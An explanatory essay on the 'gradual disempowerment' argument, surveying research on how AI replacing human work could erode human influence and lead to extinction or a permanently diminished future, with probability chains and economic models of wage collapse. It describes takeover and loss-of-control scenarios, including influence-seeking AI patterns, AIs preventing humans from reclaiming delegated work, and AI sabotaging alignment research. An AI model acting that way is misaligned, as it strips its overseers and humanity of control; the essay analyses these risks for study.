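# How a loss of human influence to AI could lead to extinction or a permanently diminished future

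## What loss of influence means, and what counts as an existential catastrophe

Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them, without a coordinated seizure of power. Most households now live on income from work, and governments depend on residents who pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment expect AI systems to do more and more of this work. They argue that if institutions no longer need people, people could lose influence over the institutions that feed, house and govern them, and might never regain it.

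The better-known danger is AI takeover, which Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. A takeover requires AI systems whose aims conflict with those of the people around them, and some act by which those systems gain power. Gradual disempowerment requires neither. For example, a bank may replace its analysts with AI and a ministry may replace its case workers, each to save money and time, without anyone deciding that humans as a whole should have less say.

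### The argument in six claims

*Position*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), is the main statement of the idea. It first appeared in January 2025 and was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, restates the paper's case as six claims. First, large societal systems such as economies and governments are roughly aligned with human interests today. Second, voting, consumer demand, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking keep them that way. Third, systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve human interests less well. Fourth, AI may outcompete people for key roles partly because it can pursue its directions more ruthlessly, which widens the gap between these systems and human interests. Fifth, misalignment in one system can spread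 to others, as when powerful economic actors sway a government. Sixth, people could in this way lose their influence permanently, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an existential catastrophe, with human extinction as the extreme case.

The first claim is meant only roughly. 80,000 Hours concedes that societal systems also produce wars and pollution, but it bases the claim on the net result, which is a larger population that is richer and lives longer than it used to.

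The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from implicit alignment, which exists because the systems need people to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated even if its ministers don't care about them. A conscript army limits what a ruler can order, because conscripts may refuse. Nobody designed these restraints, and they disappear when AI replaces the workers and conscripts, even if no law changes. Explicit controls may weaken at the same time, since people without income can't exercise consumer choice.

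A sceptic can accept all of this and still reject the third claim. Votes, courts and property law could outlast the demand for human work, and they might be enough to keep institutions serving people. Much therefore depends on how far institutions now serve people because people have formal rights, and how far because institutions depend on their work. Modern democracies offer few clean tests of this, because their voters and workers have mostly been the same people.

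### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People who lose influence can have very different living standards. In relative disempowerment, people keep or improve their standard of living but lose their share of influence. A retired bookkeeper's pension might buy better medicine and a warmer flat every year, while AI-run firms decide what gets built in her town and her council can no longer change their plans. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms, even in a rich economy. For example, a family might be unable to pay its rent in a city whose output doubled last year, because none of its members can do work that anyone will pay for.

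The bookkeeper is much better off than the family, but she may not be safe. If somebody decides to stop her pension, she can do little to oppose it. Whether a situation like hers tends to turn into one like the family's is an open question that can't be settled from the definitions alone.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Bales's finer vocabulary. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to acquire desirable things, which is close to absolute disempowerment. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future, which can happen even to people who are otherwise well off. Bales is writing about takeover, but only domination sounds much like conquest. The other two could as easily result from ordinary business decisions.

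People can delegate a task without losing influence. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that people can have it at one level and lack it at another. A family that lets software plan its meals no longer chooses each meal, but it still controls how its meals are planned if it can change the instructions or stop using the software.

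Loss of human influence does not depend mainly on weakness in individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, examines "situational disempowerment", in which reliance on an assistant leads people to distorted perceptions of reality or to value judgements that are not authentically their own. Deference to the assistant counts only if it has such a result. The study contrasts this with the structural and more permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which central systems come to exclude people and leave them fewer ways to influence those systems. Someone with sound judgement and firm values could still suffer the structural kind in full, because she could know exactly what she wanted and have no job, vote or purchase through which to get it.

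### Why obedient AI does not settle the matter

Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its user or developer intends. A system without it might deceive its makers or seek power for itself, and a takeover could begin that way. Proponents of the gradual argument think their argument holds even if engineers solve this problem and every AI system does as it is told.

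80,000 Hours sketches how people could gradually lose influence to AI. A financial firm deploys trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. Both gain power, and their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to act against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. Government officials find that they do not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully. People might notice only at this stage that the systems are advancing proxies, measures of success that do not quite match what is good for anyone. For instance, a media company's AI might raise viewing figures by making programmes more addictive, reshaping the audience's preferences in the process.

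The AI systems in this story always obey. Intent alignment ties each system to a particular user or developer, who wants to outsell a competitor or win the next election. Nobody is responsible for asking how much influence humanity as a whole still has. A firm that held back for humanity's sake would lose business to one that did not, so even managers who see the problem can do little about it alone.

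Chin and colleagues point out that the phrase "loss of control" blurs losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways. Writers often imply that the first leads to the second without showing how. Enough disruption would also deprive people of influence, even if AI gained control of nothing. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so stays hungry after a great harvest. Intent alignment is a remedy for losing control of AI systems, while gradual disempowerment is a case of losing influence over the world.

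In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as what happens by default if developers solve alignment to a given user and developer and nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could turn out very well and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "aligned" can mean more than one thing. An AI system that looked after everyone's interests might well govern better than people do, but intent alignment only means that a system serves whoever gives it instructions.

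### Two forms of existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The concept goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines an existential risk as one that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in desirable ways. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*).

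Extinction is the more obvious of the two forms, but it is a catastrophe only if it comes early. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe. Bostrom estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, each living roughly a century, early extinction would prevent about 10<sup>16</sup> human lives.

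In the other form, curtailed potential, humanity survives but permanently loses most of the good futures once open to it. In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom classed a harm as "terminal" if it either annihilates its victims or irreversibly cripples their chances of living the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, he counted both death and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal. Curtailed potential is like that prison sentence, but for a whole species. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives two versions of curtailed potential: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation stays intact but in a terrible form with little or no value.

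If gradual disempowerment stopped short of extinction, it would look more like Ord's dystopia than his collapse, since the economy might be growing throughout. The nearest match in Bostrom's scheme is "flawed realization", in which humanity, or whatever succeeds it, reaches the height of its technological powers in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that the outcome realises only a small part of the value that was possible, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix it afterwards. One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which machines replace biological minds but have no conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy its wealth, even if that wealth were enormous.

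Bostrom admits that this category depends on a value judgement in a way that extinction does not. Whether any humans are alive is a question of fact, but whether a future is dismally flawed depends on what one thinks a good future contains. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of how the world will go and disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. Hardly anyone would defend a future in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused. It is much harder to decide whether a future in which humans are comfortable but powerless is a catastrophe.

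The word "humanity" also has more than one meaning in this literature. Bostrom uses it for Earth-originating intelligent life, not the biological species, so people changing themselves into something other than *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe. Even the end of the human species might not be an existential catastrophe in this sense if worthy successors carried on. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the stricter biological sense, in which extinction means that no living human remains. They count extinction as existential on the stated assumption that humanity's prospects would end with the species. Most writing on gradual disempowerment is also about what happens to human beings.

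### Slow routes and the problem of permanence

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one. In the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or unrecoverable decline. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, groups Kasirzadeh with Kulveit and colleagues. Both describe slow processes, but Kasirzadeh's ends in collapse, whereas people could permanently lose their influence without society ever collapsing.

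A slow loss of influence is a little hard to fit to the definition of an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that such a catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", and a slow loss has no obvious moment of that sort. It can still fit if recovery becomes impossible after some point, even if nobody notices at the time.

Sienicki and Sienicki build that condition into their definition of permanent disempowerment, which requires both that people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and that no realistic means of restoring it remain. This may happen without any acute disaster, and people may be prosperous throughout. They write *H* for the influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Q* for the probability that people either keep their influence or eventually regain it. They assign no numbers to either,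 and use the notation to distinguish the two questions rather than to make a forecast. A low *H* means that people have little influence at that time, and a low *Q* means that they are unlikely to keep or regain it, but neither proves that the loss is permanent. People in two countries might have equally little say over what AI systems do, but in one a parliament could still rewrite the systems' instructions, while in the other no vote, strike or law would make any difference.

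## The step from lost influence to catastrophe, and the complaint that it is missing

A person can permanently lose all influence and still have a home, a doctor and enough to eat. Writers who expect gradual disempowerment to end in extinction therefore need a further step, in which something kills powerless people or takes away what they need to survive. They have written much less about this step than about how people could lose influence.

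### What the main accounts say

In one sentence of their summary, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes" because it would be global and permanent, and because human flourishing takes substantial resources. People who can't command resources may become unable even to feed and protect themselves.

They also explain why history is less reassuring than it looks. States have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide, but they always relied on people, and a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could keep a system running even when it fails to meet those needs. That would remove a limit on how badly a government can treat people, without giving it a reason to treat them badly. A regime that could survive the starvation of its citizens might still feed them out of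 habit or kindness, or because food is cheap.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outcompete people for land and energy, and that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive. They discuss both possibilities briefly and don't estimate how strong either pressure would be. They also compare future people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. But farmers keep cattle alive because they can sell the milk and meat, so someone would need a different reason to keep people alive if nobody would pay for their work.

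The step from lost influence to curtailed potential needs much less argument than the step to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues say that even if living standards never fell below today's, people would lose enormous potential because they could no longer direct resources towards goals they chose.

Two earlier accounts also describe disaster without a single AI system seizing power in one stroke. The older is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He doubts that a malicious AI system will take its creators by surprise, and instead describes a failure in two parts. In one part, machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe" that Christiano calls going out with a whimper. A school system might raise its test scores every year while the pupils learned less, and much the same might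 happen in medicine, policing and government. This can go far without killing anybody.

In the other part, which he calls "going out with a bang", training produces "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. These patterns can come to dominate a system's behaviour and cause sudden breakdowns, which could kill huge numbers of people if farms, hospitals and power grids depended on the failed systems. But this part relies on AI that seeks influence, so it is closer to AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

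Christiano later explained, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, why people might be unable to undo the slow version. He imagined people delegating all their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way of getting it done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to take the work back. This argument does not establish how the AIs would treat people.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single human or machine agency is the cause. In the "production web" story, automated companies trade with one another until they form a network that needs no input from companies outside it. Competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going. Critch calls such a process agent-agnostic because it does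 not depend on the character of any particular company or AI system.

The network's independence from people can't by itself explain their deaths. A network that needed nothing from people would leave them roughly where they were before it existed, unless it also took or ruined something they live on, such as farmland or water. The companies in it would also have owners. An automated firm that faithfully served its shareholders could join the same network and produce just as efficiently, so anyone making this argument has to explain at what point such a firm would start using its resources against its owners.

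Mowshowitz answers with an assumption that he thinks Kulveit and colleagues should have stated. He expects owners to let their AI systems act autonomously, because those who insist on supervising will lose to those who don't. Shareholders would then still own the firm, but their interests would no longer decide what it does with its resources. Mowshowitz thinks people are unlikely to survive disempowerment for long, since most could produce nothing that would justify the physical inputs needed to keep them alive. His other argument is mainly an analogy with weaker groups and species, which have fared badly against rivals with a far smaller advantage than AI would have over people. The analogy has some force, but the weaker party in those cases hadn't built the stronger one or written its instructions.

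Mowshowitz also separates the deaths from the point at which they become unavoidable. He describes that point with the poker term "drawing dead", which means a player is still in the hand but can't win with any card left in the deck. He quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who estimated that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away and actual extinction ten to twenty years away, partly because robotics is difficult. On those estimates, people could live for a decade or more after their extinction became unavoidable.

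### The complaint

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* complains most directly that the step from lost influence to catastrophe is missing. It asks for examples of "strong incentives to do activities that are harmful for humans", such as producing lots of emissions or no longer making food, and some analysis of how strong those incentives would be. Its author finds the existing discussion too abstract to assess and, after trying to think of concrete cases, remains unconvinced that the pressures are strong.

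Any such incentive would have to overcome three protections that the critic expects people to have: AI systems that serve their users, people's formal positions in governments and companies, and human wealth, since people would by default still own the capital. Suppose a company could earn more by covering wheat fields with data centres. It would have to outbid customers who will pay almost anything for food, then get permission from officials who need food too. The company might do this in one district. To starve a country, companies would have to do it repeatedly while everyone could see food prices rising.

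The critic finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies would lose power. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen to them. They are few and deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, and later come out to control whatever the delegates had won. A small group would then hold nearly all the power, which the critic considers quite likely and very bad, but humanity as a whole would not have lost its influence.

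The critic accepts that everyone could be disempowered even if technical alignment were solved, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Because the guess is only a ratio, someone who put the chance of those outcomes at 30% would put the chance of everyone being disempowered at about 3%, while someone who started at 5% would get about 0.5%. The guess is about the disempowerment of all humans, so extinction by this route would be less likely still.

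Kulveit replied that the critic overestimates how much control nominal leaders have. He argues that heads of government often serve the institution more than they control it, just as British officials do many things in the King's name that the King has not decided. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, with human officials rubber-stamping the results. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

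The critic responded by asking why officials wouldn't notice and change the systems' goals, and why an AI system that really served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people. Kulveit's reply explains how even a president could lose influence. But the second question is awkward for anyone predicting extinction, because a state could ignore its people's opinions and still protect their lives, which would leave them in relative disempowerment.

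The critic also questions how long the necessary conditions would last. The critic thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a danger when AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Throughout the years when people were losing influence, developers could have millions of AI researchers working on the remaining misalignment at more than a hundred times human speed. Those researchers might well fix it if they were reasonably honest, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment. The critic allows that AI might still stay somewhat misaligned without seeking power, either because the problem proves very hard or because companies find that truthful AI makes them look bad and stop offering it.

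The critic also tries to build the best case for gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and people come to accept AI systems pursuing preferences of their own. Anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends and return the little that remains to the user. Humanity ends up wasting nearly everything it could have had. Nobody dies, which makes the story more believable, because the elites who could stop the process are in no personal danger and have only weak selfish motives to try.

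The critic finds the story much harder to believe when it ends with everyone dying, since people would probably see this coming and try hard to coordinate. It might take many decades of cultural change to make them accept their own replacement or deny that it was happening. This is a serious difficulty for accounts that end in extinction, because the more plainly a process threatens people's lives, the more reason they have to fight it. A separate criticism is that these accounts leave out social conflict altogether. But a reason to resist is of little use to people who lack the means, and if Davidad's order of events is right, the threat to their lives becomes obvious only after they have lost control.

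### What the 70–80% estimate covers

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has conceded that the last step is uncertain. On a podcast recorded in August 2025, the host Rob Wiblin asked him why human ownership of AI wouldn't protect people. Duvenaud replied that a small group of people who nominally owned a vast machine economy might not have their property rights respected. He then called this "one of the fuzzier parts of this whole story". He said that keeping people alive might be very cheap, and that he had no conclusive argument ruling out that they could collect some small rent forever.

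His historical comparisons have the same gap. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. As Duvenaud understands it, aristocrats ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. Kings became figureheads. These are good examples of owners losing influence, but few people would call what followed destitution. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that kings didn't lose their powers quietly either. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave way knowing what had happened to others. On that reading, kings lost power largely through force or the threat of it.

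Duvenaud nevertheless puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, so the figure is not the probability that gradual disempowerment kills everyone. He mentions the possibility that people have instead been forced to become poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

Duvenaud's figure also includes sudden disasters. When Wiblin asked him to divide it between acute and gradual disempowerment, he gave one overall number. In the future he considers most likely, people lose some influence gradually, and then an alignment failure or a much faster takeover interrupts this process. An unknown share of the 70–80% therefore comes from AI takeover.

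Most of the rest depends on Duvenaud's values. He expects competition to replace people with something that cares about growth and nothing else he would recognise as important. If he counted a flourishing competition among such successors as a good outcome, his estimate would drop by at least 60 percentage points, to 5–10%, even though his predictions would be the same. The remaining 5–10% is roughly the chance he gives to a stable dominant power that gets its values mostly wrong.

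### The argument as a chain

It is easier to see where people disagree if one writes the argument as a series of steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

1. People lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture.
2. AI-run institutions stop supplying something people need, or take resources they live on.
3. People's protections fail, so that no property right, law, transfer or custom makes good the loss.
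4. People never recover what they have lost.
5. The result is extinction or curtailed potential.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the five conditional probabilities. If each is 0.7, the product is 0.17, and if each is 0.9, it is 0.59. Someone who finds every step likely can therefore still think the catastrophe unlikely, and a modest disagreement about each step becomes a large disagreement about the outcome.

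A single unlikely step also greatly lowers the combined probability. Four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give less than 0.07. A sceptic can accept almost everything Kulveit and colleagues write about the loss of influence, reject only the claim that people's protections would fail, and conclude that extinction by this route is improbable.

These multiplications are valid only if each number is conditional on the steps before it. People often estimate each step as though it were unrelated to the others, which gives the wrong answer when the steps have a common cause. Suppose competition between firms and states is equally likely to be fierce, which makes every step 0.9 likely, or mild, which makes every step 0.5 likely. Each step then has an average probability of 0.7, and multiplying five of those gives 0.17 again. But the probability of all five steps is 0.59 if competition is fierce and 0.03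 if it is mild, so the correct answer is the average of those, 0.31. Each step that happens is evidence that competition is fierce, which makes the later steps more likely. After the first four have happened, the probability of the fifth is about 0.87.

Several routes could lead to catastrophe, which raises its total probability. People might lose their food supply, their land or a habitable climate. If three independent routes each had a probability of 0.17, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 0.42. But the routes aren't independent, because they all begin with the same loss of influence. If that loss has a probability of 0.7 and only the later steps are separate, the total is 0.39, and adding more routes can't raise it above 0.7. If the routes also depend on the same protections and the same chances of recovery, and differ only in what people lose, the total falls to 0.23. Sharing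 steps therefore makes extra routes add less to the total, even though a common cause within a single chain makes catastrophe more likely than multiplying the probabilities of its steps would imply.

The number of steps depends partly on how one chooses to divide the argument. A sceptic could split each step in two, leave every probability at 0.7, and bring the total below 0.03 without any new evidence. Proponents can raise the total by merging steps. It helps to ask whether each step could still fail once the earlier ones had happened.

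The chain to curtailed potential can be much shorter. People lose their influence, they never regain it, and most good futures are permanently closed to them. This can happen without anyone taking their food or cancelling their pensions. If each of these three steps has a probability of 0.7, the chain has a probability of 0.34, twice the figure for the full chain. The complaint about missing incentives is therefore a strong objection to predictions of extinction but a weak one to predictions of curtailed potential.

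### A formal version

Sienicki and Sienicki set out a more formal way of adding up the risk. They use *E* for an existential outcome, which in their scheme is human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment, and *C* for a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause. *Q*<sub>cat</sub> is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if the catastrophe happens. The total risk is then:

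*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*<sub>cat</sub>) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

Gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term, since it need not involve a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe has a probability of 0.10, that people would avoid a permanent loss in 80% of such cases, and that the last term is 0.05. The total probability of a permanent loss is then 0.02 plus 0.05, or 0.07. A perfect recovery plan would remove the 0.02 but leave the 0.05, because those cases involve no disaster to recover from.

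The formula holds whatever the numbers are, and Sienicki and Sienicki estimate none of them. Their sequence for gradual disempowerment leads from the transfer of important decisions to AI to a permanent loss of influence, and each transition needs its own evidence. The sequence is close to the short chain for curtailed potential. If a gradual loss of influence did end in mass starvation, an assessor might well count it as a catastrophe and move that case into the first part of the formula.

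They ask much more of anyone who predicts extinction. People live far apart, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and may be able to adapt after their institutions are gone. An account of extinction must explain why nobody would survive, not even people who already live largely outside the modern economy. Evidence that AI could wreck the world economy, or that civilisation could collapse, would not be enough, because people could survive both.

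Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a useful safeguard can make a conditional probability look worse. Suppose people would recover from eight of ten equally likely catastrophes, and a new safeguard prevents six of those eight and one of the other two. The chance of recovery, given a catastrophe, drops from 80% to 67%, although the safeguard has halved the number of permanent losses. Anyone estimating the long chain could likewise mistake a useful law for a harmful one, since a law that stopped the milder cases early would leave only the more severe ones for the later steps.

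### What a complete account would have to specify

A complete account would start with who loses influence. If a few hundred people keep control of the AI systems, the result is a concentration of power, and everyone else's fate depends largely on what those few hundred want. If they lose control too, the account has to explain why they failed to act on warnings that their own AI systems could have given them.

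The account would also need to specify what people lose, and to compare what someone gains by taking it with what it would cost to leave it alone. The claim that AI systems will want land is too vague to assess without knowing how much land people need, how much more it would earn in another use, and who would collect the difference. The comparison could change over time, because a plot that is hardly worth taking when the machine economy is small might be worth a great deal after that economy has grown a thousandfold. The account would then have to identify which protection should have prevented the loss and explain why it failed.

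Timing matters as much as incentives. Duvenaud imagines a possibly long and comfortable period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them, before some basic resource becomes scarce. Davidad's figures imply a gap of perhaps five to nineteen years between losing control and dying. A long gap gives people more time to organise, but also more time to forget how to run things for themselves. However long the gap is, the account has to include an explanation of what people could still do once they understood the danger and why it would not be enough.

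Permanence needs separate evidence because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, people's failure to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that they never will. A prediction of extinction would also have to explain how the last survivors die, and a prediction of permanently reduced potential would have to say which futures were no longer possible and why losing them was drastic.

Some of this might be measurable. Duvenaud admits that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are vague and hard to turn into testable questions. Another of Kulveit's co-authors, Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with others on an index of gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud is helping to train language models only on text written before a cut-off such as 1930. Researchers can then check how well a forecasting method predicts the headlines of 1940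 and improve it. They can apply the improved method to a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast the headlines of 2035.

The method should be most useful for the early part of the chain, because history has examples of groups gaining and losing power. It will be harder to trust for the last step, because no past economy could do without people.

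## How an economy could stop supplying people's needs

If an AI company outbids a farmer for a field, people lose the bread that the field would have supplied. People could also lose bread through neglect, which happens when suppliers stop serving them because it is no longer profitable, even if nobody else wants the land or anything else used to make the bread. For example, a mill closes because too few of its customers can still pay, and the site then stands empty.

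Neglect and outbidding threaten different goods. AI-run firms can outbid people only for things the firms also use, such as land and electricity. Neglect mostly endangers things machines don't need, such as food, medicine and clean drinking water. Roads and power lines should survive neglect because AI-run firms would keep paying for them.

Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and payments for labour about 60%. Shops supply ordinary people with coffee because those people have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. If AI replaced that work, wages would fall, and household spending would fall with them. Firms would invest in whatever sold better, and the farms, warehouses and pharmacies that serve people would shrink and be less well maintained. Kulveit and colleagues expect resource-intensive goods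 to become more expensive first and some necessities to become effectively unavailable later, though virtual entertainment and pleasant drugs might stay plentiful.

They attribute this to people commanding an ever-smaller share of economic resources, but a shrinking share would not cause it by itself. A grocer whose customers spend as much as they did last year can stay open even if the rest of the economy has grown a hundredfold. His business is at risk only if their spending falls or his costs rise. The argument therefore depends on how far wages would fall and on what people could live on besides wages.

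### How far wages could fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can. They divide work into small tasks, each of which only people can do until technology advances far enough for machines to do it too. The tasks complement one another, so extra machine work is of limited use while some tasks still require people.

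Automation can raise or lower wages. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that only people can do, but it also crowds people into fewer of those tasks. If tasks are automated faster than new machines are built, some people end up doing work that machines can also do, and an extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine.

Korinek and Suh's starting values show how far wages could fall. With about 61% of tasks automated, their formula gives output of 2.14 per worker and a wage of 1.40, in arbitrary units. If AI abruptly raised the automated share to 82% before anyone built more machines, output would rise to 2.80 per worker, but the wage would fall by 64%, to 0.50. Automating the remaining 18% of tasks would not lower the wage further.

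They simulate four futures. If firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise too. If AI can do every task within twenty years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the twenty years are up, while growth settles at 18% a year. If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse but begin to recover around year nine, when the economy has accumulated enough machines to make labour scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) restates these scenarios and concludes from their differences that economic policy must be able to adapt. Even a temporary collapse in wages could do lasting damage, because suppliers that close during it may not return when wages recover.

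Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic in *We Won't be Missed*. He asks what a worker's labor is worth once computing power can do any job at some cost. If it takes $30 of computing power to do what a translator does in an hour, no employer will pay the translator more than $30 an hour. More generally, the hourly wage can't exceed *A* × *CEU*, where *A* is the value of a unit of computing power and *CEU* ("compute-equivalent units") is the number of units needed to replace an hour of the worker's most demanding work. This limit is above zero because computing power is scarce, and a worker who does the job frees some of it for another use.

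Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and crafts are probably supplementary. He finds that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs to themselves, but only at wages below the limit, because above it firms would automate those jobs too.

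Labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing power keeps growing and the limit on wages does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, and that all the computers in the economy might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion brains performing 10<sup>18</sup> each would add less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> to that total.

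Yet Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, workers could set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce what they did before. He admits this argument fails if the zone needs other scarce resources, because it would have to compete with the AGI economy for them.

This is compatible with the collapse that Korinek and Suh predict, because the two results compare full automation with different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is 0.50, which is much lower than at the start of the simulation but exactly what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They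 add that if the shareholders of AGI firms gained overwhelming political power, workers might not even receive what their work was worth.

If wages collapse, it may take a long time, because AI isn't always cheaper than people at the tasks it can do. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

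### From lower wages to closed suppliers

Neglect can't occur in either of these models. Korinek and Suh assume a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When its wage collapses, its income from capital more than makes up the difference, and it keeps spending. Both models have only one kind of output, so bread can't disappear while other goods remain. For neglect to happen, many people must own little besides their ability to work, and they must need things that the owners of capital don't buy in large quantities.

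In Korinek and Suh's simulations, a unit of capital earns about 0.16 a year at the start and 0.50 once labour is no longer scarce, which suggests why investors might move their money. A water company whose pipes still earned 0.16 would struggle to find anyone to pay for new ones, so it would have to raise its prices or let the pipes decay. Its customers would also be less able to pay. A day's wage would rent a unit of equipment for one day, down from nearly nine. Haircuts might stay affordable because they are mostly labour, but water and medicines need a lot of equipment.

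Investment in people might stop even earlier. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop paying for skills once AI looks likely to replace them, before it has done so. Duvenaud similarly told Wiblin he expected investors to abandon universities because automation offered a better return. This could matter a good deal later, since people who have never learned to farm or nurse can't easily fall back on doing these things for one another.

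Fixed costs can turn a slow loss of customers into a sudden closure. Suppose a medicine's factory and delivery network cost $60 million a year to run, however many patients there are, plus $50 a year for each patient. Everyone pays the same price, and nobody can afford more than $200 a year.

| Patients | Yearly cost per patient |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $110 |
| 600,000 | $150 |
| 500,000 | $170 |
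| 400,000 | $200 |
| 380,000 | $208 |

Each patient who drops out raises the price for those who remain. The network just breaks even with 400,000 patients and closes with 380,000, even though each of those 380,000 would pay four times what it costs to supply one more person. The number of patients could also fall below 400,000 all at once. Suppose that 120,000 of the patients can afford only $160. When the total falls to 500,000, the price has to rise to $170, so those 120,000 leave together, and the remaining 380,000 are too few to keep the network open.

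Other suppliers would then be in more danger of closing. A firm that sells glass vials to six medicine makers loses a customer whenever one of them closes, and has to charge the rest more.

### Starving where there is food

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known account of how people can starve without a general shortage of food. He pointed out that starvation means some people don't have enough to eat, and that a food shortage is only one possible cause.

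What a person can get depends on what he can legitimately claim, which Sen calls an entitlement. In his example, somebody owns a loaf because he bought it with money from selling an umbrella. He owned the umbrella because he had made it himself, with bamboo from land he inherited. His "exchange entitlement" is the set of all the combinations of goods he could get in exchange for what he owns, including his labour. If none of those combinations contains enough food, he will starve unless someone gives him charity.

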